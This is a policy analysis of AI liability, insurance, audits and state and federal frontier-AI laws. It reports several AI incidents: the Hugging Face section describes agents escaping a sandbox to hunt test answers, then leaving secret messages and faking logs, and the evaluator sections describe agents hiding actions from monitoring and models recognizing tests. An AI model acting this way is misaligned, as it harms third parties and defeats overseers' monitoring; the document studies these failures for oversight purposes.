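Nuclear power shows that a dangerous industry can be safe while its liability is limited. It doesn't show whether the limit made plants less safe, because the same act covered every commercial plant in the country, leaving no uncapped American plants to compare. Operators also had a strong financial reason to prevent a meltdown, which would destroy their own expensive plant. An AI developer doesn't face the same loss, because its model would still work after helping a terrorist.

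### How insurers have treated AI risk

Insurance can strengthen or weaken the threat of lawsuits. If the developer in the invented example bought full coverage at a fixed price, its insurer would pay the damages, and spending $50 million on extra testing would save the developer nothing. Economists call this loss of incentive moral hazard. The incentive would return if the insurer charged $72 million less to cover a model that had gone through the testing.

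Insurers have reduced risk well in some industries and badly in others. According to Trout, some have enforced safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research, while others have charged too little in order to win business or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Trout thinks insurers could make frontier AI safer, but probably only if the government required developers to insure against catastrophes and encouraged a specialized insurer to form, ideally one that the developers owned jointly. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which is building an AI insurance business, though the company did not fund the research.

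So far, the insurance industry has mostly tried to limit its exposure. In July 2025, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for US insurers, published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. Another removes only coverage for personal and advertising injury. The third removes bodily injury and property damage from the coverage for products and finished work. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion, which removes coverage for almost any use or development of AI from policies that protect executives and professionals.

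Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a review found 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from none a year earlier. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Filing an exclusion lets an insurer use it, but the records do not show how many customers have one in their policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* calls the rollout limited so far, and AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told Illinois regulators it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

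Most AI coverage is still "silent", meaning that an ordinary policy neither includes nor excludes AI. The insurance broker Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category, according to an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Another broker, Marsh, told insurers that month that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to go elsewhere.

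Some insurers now sell policies written for AI. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* lists products from Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo. Armilla requires ongoing checks on a model's quality, and Testudo began selling coverage for lawsuits over generative AI in January 2026. Leading cyber insurers now expressly cover security failures caused by AI, but Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Bloomberg Law found that some AI policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, and every frontier model fits that description.

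These policies would cover only a small fraction of the damage from a catastrophe. Munich Re's limit is $50 million, or 2.5% of the harm in the invented example. AIUC, which has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the risk, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. That is 2,000 times Munich Re's limit. Testudo's chief executive told the Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of coverage if anyone sold it. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports.

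Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. According to AI Central, an Aon executive said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. But a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, and insurers cannot rely on unaffected customers' premiums to pay for them.

The shortage of insurance coverage has mixed effects on safety. A large developer without insurance has to pay damages itself, which gives it a strong reason to prevent harms it can afford to pay for. But it has no insurer to examine its models or question an overconfident chief executive. Most of the new exclusions affect businesses that use AI. A hospital that loses its coverage may choose its models more carefully or insist that the developer promise to pay for mistakes, which could influence developers even if no patient sues. But a small clinic without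 insurance may be unable to pay a patient who does sue.

### What evidence would settle the question

Good studies of deterrence are hard to design even in medicine, where injuries are common. *Does Malpractice Liability Promote Patient Safety?* (Saks and Landsman 2022) examines what a study needs to detect a real effect and avoid finding a false one. Frontier AI adds two difficulties.

One difficulty in measuring whether liability makes developers safer is that catastrophes are rare. Suppose that stricter liability halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 95% under the stricter law and about 90% without it, so researchers could learn almost nothing from a decade without one. They would have to study more frequent events, such as break-ins by AI agents, thefts of model weights, and releases that developers delay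 for safety reasons.

Comparing states would also be a poor test of whether liability makes developers safer. A hospital in Texas works under Texas law, but a developer usually sells the same model everywhere. If Illinois adopted strict liability and developers made their models safer in response, those models would be safer in Ohio too, and a study comparing the two states would wrongly find no effect.

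Researchers could compare different kinds of harm instead. If Congress made developers liable for hacking by their agents and changed nothing else, outside testers could measure how often each developer's agents hacked into systems before and after the law, and how often they did other forbidden things, such as lying about whether they had finished a task. If hacking fell and the other behavior didn't, that would be good evidence that liability worked, unless other rules or public anger had also singled out hacking. Outsiders would have to run the tests, because a developer that feared lawsuits might look for fewer incidents and so report fewer.

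Company records would help show why developers changed their behavior. Court cases could reveal whether managers approved a safeguard because lawyers warned them about damages, or rejected one because they expected to win in court. Insurers' records could show whether better-tested models earned lower premiums and then produced fewer claims.

The effect of liability on catastrophic risk would need a separate test. Outside experts could measure whether developers facing heavier liability also improved the safeguards that stop their models from helping users with pathogens, a kind of help that may never have led to a lawsuit. If developers addressed hacking but neglected those safeguards, liability would have worked only on harms that people already sue over.

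## Whether regulators and auditors can judge the risk in time

Officials can prevent harm only if they recognize that a model is dangerous while it still looks harmless, but its developer usually knows far more about the risk than they do. The case for regulating frontier models before they cause harm therefore depends on how much outsiders can learn about them, and how quickly. Much of the evidence so far concerns Anthropic, whose risk reports outsiders have reviewed several times.

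### SB 53's first year

The public knows little about how California's SB 53 has worked in its first year, because incident reports are confidential and the state's first anonymized summary is not due until 2027. The attorney general does not appear to have sued any developer under the act. Outsiders could not tell a year without serious incidents from one in which developers failed to report them.

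Companies' safety frameworks are public, but many predate the law. By February 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had listed safety policies from at least eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. That July, the French nonprofit SaferAI scored such policies on 65 criteria, including whether a company has outsiders test its models. SaferAI's chief executive thought many companies were still far from what experts consider adequate, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

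SB 53 has not made every framework specific, as Bullock found with xAI's. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" for the law and a separate voluntary plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the compliance framework is weaker and contains nothing binding on models used only inside the company. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Because SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its statutory framework, a company has a reason to put its more ambitious promises in another document.

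Even a specific promise can be hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if such a model could also work on its own for long periods. An attorney general who sued would have had to prove what the framework meant and how autonomous the model was.

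Developers can also be wrong about their own safeguards. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on about 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August. If an auditor had asked in January whether the filters were working, Anthropic would probably have said yes.

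### What METR could conclude about Anthropic's models

Anthropic disclosed the gap in a 186-page report on the risks from the models it had by July 15, 2026. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as "low". In February it had called that risk "very low". The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) runs roughly as follows:

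1. The models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to cause much harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations could also escape notice, but the expected harm from it is low.
5. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm, though Anthropic is less sure of this for the kind of misalignment in step 3.

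Step 3 is especially hard to check because a deceptive model could behave well whenever it recognized a test. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations and acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they wrote for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

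Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

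They agreed because they judged the model too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims. That reason becomes less reassuring as models improve. If Anthropic's methods cannot detect a rise in risk, its next report could wrongly reach the same conclusion about a more dangerous model.

METR had already criticized Anthropic's reasoning about another danger, that AI could take over research and development and speed it up beyond human control. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. By November METR had seen far more internal data. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)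 called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A favorable review is good evidence of safety only if the reviewers are likely to find serious flaws. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and reviewers never raise a false alarm. If they catch nine such flaws in ten, a favorable review cuts the chance of a flaw to about 1%. If they catch only one in ten, the chance is still about 9%. Nobody yet knows where reviews of frontier models fall between those two detection rates.

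### Models that change faster than the reviews

METR's misalignment review appeared 97 days after the date the risk report covered. By then METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, ahead of its September release. A late review can still improve the next report, but it cannot prevent the company from using the model in the three months before the review appears.

The delay is becoming a bigger problem. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. At that pace, Illinois's yearly audit would cover what used to be two years of change, and a six-month assessment under the FRONTIER Act would cover what used to be a year of change. The estimate is rough, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*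 gives METR's range for the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether a model can automate research have saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models now score too high for the tests to distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. A law that named particular tests could be out of date before its first audit. Regulators would do better to require continuous access and let evaluators replace the tests.

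### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic moved toward continuous access on October 15, when it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The terms of such reviews vary widely.

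| Review in 2026 | What the evaluators can see | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR on the pace of research at Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews | Could redact anything non-public |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto over findings on risk; can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
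| SecureBio on biological and chemical weapons at Anthropic | Limited information for a review of one chapter of the risk report | Must approve publication |
| METR and Redwood Research on monitoring at OpenAI | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Could redact, and the evaluators could not reveal that it had |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's tiers and reports that both companies had earlier sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish.

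The OpenAI review was a three-week pilot that ended on August 11. The two evaluators found a way for AI agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, and a possible way for its coding agents to bypass security limits, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, and the public got a broad summary. The company said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

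Redactions can leave readers with a conclusion they cannot check. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and on this subject it is also a safety reason, but it lets a company hide the most important facts because they are important. A government office with the power to read the full version would reduce the problem without helping competitors.

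Secrecy need not be this extensive. METR also ran a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes.

Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, which makes it more independent than an auditor who needs the client's fee. But AI companies give it free access to their models and choose who reviews them, so a developer that disliked METR's findings could pick another evaluator the next year. Auditors in Illinois will at least have a legal right to information, so a developer won't be able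 to punish a critical auditor by withholding it.

Companies have some reason to limit evaluators' access. METR, an outside evaluator, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with deep access to several developers' systems would be a much more valuable target.

### What the government can do itself

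CAISI would be the natural office to check such work, but it is small and cannot compel anyone to cooperate. At $250,000 per employee in pay and overhead, its $15 million annual budget would cover 60 people and leave nothing for computing. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, nearly five times that budget, though it may spend the money over several years.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their developers. It cannot require developers to submit a model, order a fix or block a release. Even in the new voluntary reviews, the National Security Agency decides which models they cover. Congress could give CAISI stronger powers by passing one law, but hiring people able to use them would take longer.

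### Two older systems of private checking

Public companies have long chosen and paid the auditors who check their accounts. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and required independent board members to choose the auditor. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work.

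The client still pays, and audits are still often weak. The board's inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose riskier audits, so the typical audit is probably better, and a weak audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. But AI auditing lacks accounting's settled standards and century of practice. Investors know about the weak audits only because somebody inspects the auditors. Illinois has no such inspector for AI auditors, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke an assessor's license.

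Aircraft certification is a more worrying precedent. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of a manufacturer approve parts of its designs on the government's behalf. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX under this system, even though a single faulty sensor could cause its flight-control software to push the nose down. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

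After an investigation, the House transportation committee concluded in September 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and that Boeing had withheld crucial information. Boeing did not tell the FAA, for instance, that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

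The committee also found that the FAA had made too little use of what it knew. After the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months later. The FAA had thousands of staff and clear authority to ground the plane. Better information about AI models will likewise do little to prevent harm if the official who receives it is reluctant to act.

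METR's staff are more independent than Boeing's employees were. But METR, like the FAA, depends on the company to disclose the important information, and it has no power to stop a model from being used.

### Whether partial information is worth having

Supporters of outside review can answer that even a flawed review turns up facts that would otherwise stay hidden. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. This case came to light because Anthropic had to prepare the evidence, before METR had reviewed anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to its paper *An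 alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

METR's study of research speed changed informed opinion even though it was heavily redacted. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and many readers now expect powerful AI sooner. An estimate from people who spent 11 weeks with internal data is better evidence than the company's own statement or an outside guess, though skeptics fairly complain that they cannot check it.

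The reply is convincing for reviews that look for faults and publish them. It is weaker for reviews that end in approval, because a partial search can find flaws but cannot rule out others. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors would have to judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate, which METR could not do with confidence for misalignment. If officials treated a favorable judgment as proof of safety, they might become less careful while serious risks remained. Congress could lower that risk by requiring assessors to publish what they could not examine. Its June draft would have required each assessment to describe its limits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

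### Evidence that would settle the matter

The most direct way to test evaluators would be to plant known faults in a model and count how many they find. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model requests, did not. One experiment with a deliberate flaw does not prove that evaluators would catch a natural one in a more capable model, but a regulator could repeat the test with each new generation of models and publish the detection rate. The higher the rate, the stronger the case for relying on auditors' approval rather than on limits that do not depend on it.

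Regulators could also test whether payment distorts audit results. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories normally picked and paid their own auditors. At randomly chosen factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. There are too few frontier developers for an experiment of that size, but Illinois or Congress could assign auditors in the same way and see whether their reports became harsher.

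California's first summary of incidents, due in 2027, will offer a simpler way to check whether developers report incidents as required. By then, embedded evaluators and journalists will have uncovered some incidents independently. If the state received reports of nearly all those that met the legal definition, officials would have reason to trust what developers tell them, but if many went unreported, officials would need their own inspectors.

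## How regulation and liability would help or obstruct each other

A safety plan or incident report that a developer writes for a regulator can later be shown to a jury. Developers know this, so fear of a lawsuit can change what they write. Lawmakers also have to decide how much obeying the rules should protect a developer in court.

### Safety plans and incident reports as evidence

A plaintiff in a negligence case has to show what a careful developer would have done, and courts have not yet said what that is. Developers' published frameworks can serve as evidence. Suppose four developers promise that a person will watch every test of a model's hacking skills, and a fifth lets such a test run unattended. The plaintiff can show the jury the four promises. The plaintiff's argument would be even simpler if the fifth developer had made the same promise and broken it.

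Courts don't always accept that argument. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), an operagoer fell on a woman in the dark and injured her. The injured woman cited the opera house's own policy of having ushers escort people to their seats. New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. A developer sued in New York could also argue that its framework demanded more than reasonable care. But the opera house had no legal duty to follow its policy, whereas the RAISE Act will require large developers to follow their frameworks.

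Breaking a statute can weigh more heavily against a developer in court than breaking a promise. California courts presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a law meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of injury the victim suffered. A victim could argue that SB 53 is such a law. The developer would answer that the act is meant to inform officials and the public, and that legislators chose not to let victims sue over a breach. No court appears to have decided this yet.

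Incident reports can help plaintiffs as well. All three states exempt the reports from public records laws, but the exemptions only limit what officials release, so a plaintiff can still demand the developer's own copy in discovery. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act exempts assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, but no clause stops a plaintiff from using them in court.

A developer's lawyers may therefore advise it to promise less. "We monitor high-risk tests as appropriate" is much safer in court than "a person watches every high-risk test". They may also advise against reporting a borderline incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a similar problem with risk assessments. If a company must report only what its own assessments turn up, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, it has a reason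 to do them badly or skip them. The paper proposes setting minimum requirements and letting companies submit some reports in anonymous, combined form.

Railroads must report accidents to the federal government, but Congress long ago barred anyone from using those reports in a suit for damages over the accident. Injured passengers can still question the crew and demand the maintenance records. The same rule would suit AI incident reports, because officials would get franker reports and victims could still prove their case from the underlying logs.

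It would work poorly for safety frameworks, because a framework's force comes from the public promise it makes. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements would be a better way to fix vague frameworks.

### When following the rules is a defense

American law gives very different answers on whether a company that obeyed a safety regulator can still owe damages.

Federal certification gives aircraft makers little protection from lawsuits. The federal aviation statute calls the government's design rules "minimum standards", and the law firm Robb & Robb describes certification as a baseline that does not block state lawsuits. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the government's certification of an airplane engine was not enough reason to throw out a widow's suit over the engine's design.

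Texas courts presume that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if the product met a mandatory federal safety standard that covered the risk in question. The injured person can overcome the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government.

The makers of some medical devices are nearly immune from liability to patients. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst during heart treatment, and the patient sued under state law. The Supreme Court ruled that federal law barred the suit because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device after a full review. Patients can still sue if the company broke the FDA's requirements.

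The Court has not extended that protection to devices that get only a light review, which checks whether they are similar to existing devices. In the 1990s, the FDA spent about 20 hours on this review, compared with about 1,200 hours on a full one. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed suits over a pacemaker that had gone through only the light review.

For AI too, a shield from liability is defensible only if an official has examined the product and decided that it is safe enough. None of the state laws, not even Illinois's, provides for such a decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed assessor would judge whether the safeguards were adequate, but that judgment might not apply to the model the company was running three months later.

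The FRONTIER Act has no clause on whether a favorable assessment would protect a developer in court, so most judges would probably treat such an assessment as some evidence of care. An unfavorable one would be very damaging, because a developer that ignored a recommended fix would have to explain to a jury why a licensed expert had signed an opinion calling its response inadequate. Liability would therefore help make up for the bill's failure to plainly require such fixes.

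### Immunity for licensed assessors

Section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act would limit lawsuits against the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that assess AI models. If an IVO had a license when it assessed a model that later caused a catastrophe, only people who suffered serious physical injuries and the families of those who died could sue it over the resulting losses, and only for "willful misconduct".

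Such a suit would be very hard to win, for several reasons:

- The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects the makers of pandemic vaccines and drugs. The assessor must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a danger so great that harm was highly probable.
- The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, which is more than a civil case normally requires.
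- The plaintiff could not demand the assessor's files until a judge had had the chance to rule on a motion to dismiss.
- An assessor that had followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules, guidelines and recommendations could not be guilty of willful misconduct at all.

An assessor that signed a favorable report without opening the test results would probably escape liability to the victims, because liability requires a wrongful purpose and laziness does not count as one. A business that lost only money could not sue even over a deliberately false report. The 2005 law set up a fund for people seriously injured by the products it protects, but the FRONTIER Act has no such fund.

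The case for immunity is that assessors might refuse the work without it. A firm with $20 million in annual revenue could not pay for a $2 billion disaster and might find no insurer willing to cover one. The sponsors' June draft already offered assessors a liability shield, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

AI assessors have reason to fear being sued. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in new shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. Courts could treat a careless AI assessor the same way.

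But the proposed immunity goes further than that fear justifies. Congress could instead make assessors liable for recklessness, up to the amount of insurance the Under Secretary required them to carry. As written, the bill relies on the threat of losing a license, which works only if officials are willing to revoke one.

The immunity could also weaken cases against developers. A developer could tell the jury that a licensed expert had approved its safeguards. If the jury accepted that as proof of reasonable care, the victims would lose their case against the developer and have no case against the expert.

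The immunity would also produce odd results because it covers only the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". A careless assessor would be immune if a model seriously injured 60 people, but patients could sue the assessor under state law if the model injured 40 and did little damage to property. The firms that carry out the yearly compliance audits would get no immunity.

### Whether section 9 would block a state liability law

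Section 9 would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but it preserves "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers, so victims could still bring ordinary negligence claims. It is less clear whether the clause would preserve a state law written specifically for AI, such as the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes.

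Read narrowly, section 9 would not preempt the model bill. The bill would make developers pay for harm but would not require them to disclose, audit or report anything. It does target AI developers, but a law outside the three subjects doesn't need an exception. Rep. Lori Trahan's office supports this reading in its summary, writing that section 9 "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies".

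Nuclear power also offers a precedent. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, but in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this did not bar a jury from awarding $10 million in punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination.

On a broad reading, section 9 would block at least part of such a law. It covers any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement", and courts have often treated liability as a requirement. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a ban on state "requirements" for cigarette labels could extend to lawsuits (Sharkey 2010). The National Academies quote a 2014 ruling that a judge-made rule can undermine a federal aim "just as surely" as a statute can.

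A developer could therefore argue that heavy liability would in practice force it to hire auditors and publish warnings, and that the exception for general laws does not cover a law about AI. States could not rely on the presumption against preemption, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that it no longer applies when a statute has an express preemption clause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019).

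Even a clause that preserves lawsuits may not protect all of them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a suit over a car without an airbag, although the federal statute preserved common-law claims. Regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices, and the suit would have defeated that choice. A developer could argue that Congress had likewise chosen to allow models whose benefits outweigh their catastrophic risks.

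The narrow reading is better, because section 9 applies only to obligations "with respect to" the three subjects. An analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website warned that the failed 2025 moratorium would have blocked wrongful death suits, but that moratorium covered state regulation of AI in general. The broad reading is most persuasive when applied to a state AI law that makes a developer liable for failing to warn of a catastrophic risk or failing to hire an auditor. A pure strict liability law would be safer, since the victim would not have to prove any such failure.

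Developers would still raise section 9 in the first big case, and victims might wait years for courts to resolve the uncertainty. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warns that courts may apply the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. Obernolte told the Los Angeles Times, in *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, that "you don't want to have 50 different state requirements" for every product, and developers could make the same complaint about 50 liability rules. Congress could settle the matter with one sentence preserving every state law that imposes liability for harm, including laws written for AI.

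ARI objects that preemption would begin at once, while the market for assessors would take years to develop. Developers would also have a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire their first compliance auditors. In the meantime, if courts let section 9 displace the existing state laws, lawsuits under general law would be the main check on weak safeguards.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI had turned off some of their usual safeguards and put them in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Without being told to, the agents got out and went looking for the answers to the test at Hugging Face.

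Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company had notified law enforcement. On July 20, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and informed Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI told the public the next day. A spokesperson said OpenAI had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

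OpenAI probably had no duty under any state AI law to report the incident. Nobody was hurt, so the only part of California's definition of a reportable incident that might apply was the one about a model deceiving its developer. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force.

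That conclusion is more doubtful than it sounded. Arnold and Llerena went through the definition in July and found each part of it arguable:

- The agents had to use deceptive techniques against OpenAI, and little was then known about whether they had hidden what they were doing.
- This had to happen outside a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for tests arguably did not apply.
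- The deception had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest part to satisfy, since the break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

In late August, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This made the evidence of deception much stronger than it had been at the hearing, although the dispute over catastrophic risk remained. Under the law, a company has to decide whether an incident meets a complicated test before anyone outside has the facts. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the loss of control within 72 hours, whatever methods the agents used.

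Sen. Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

State officials used their general powers instead. Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 4, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and California's attorney general also opened an investigation.

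These inquiries could fill an important gap left by METR and Redwood Research, which had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the failures. They could study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. What OpenAI knew in May would matter a great deal in a negligence suit. Fear of liability would lead a company to set these same limits, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for them.

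Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a complete record of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power to build defenses, according to TechSpot. OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, and no later payment appears to be public. OpenAI did give Hugging Face access to its models for cyber defense (OpenAI, 2026).

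A lawsuit might have won Hugging Face much less than $100 million. The company's known losses were mainly the cost of investigating the attack and rebuilding its systems, and negligence law often does not cover purely financial losses. A claim under the federal hacking statute would face the problem of proving intent, and *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) leaves open whether the statute applies to a company whose agent acted on its own.

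### An escaped agent in a hospital network

A more harmful escape would test the rules further. In this invented case, a very large developer's framework promises that a person will watch every test of a model's hacking skills. The developer lets tests run unwatched for 20 days. On the last day, an agent escapes and disables the computers of a California hospital chain. Sixty patients suffer serious injuries, and the losses come to $2 billion:

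- $120 million for the patients' injuries;
- $180 million for ruined equipment and data at the hospitals;
- $700 million in revenue that the hospitals lose while they repair the damage;
- $1 billion in revenue that other businesses lose, such as clinics and suppliers that depend on the hospitals.

The table assumes that investigators trace the attack to the developer and that it reports the incident on time.

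| Rule | Likely fine | What victims could recover | Power to stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million for the broken promise | Nothing under the act | None |
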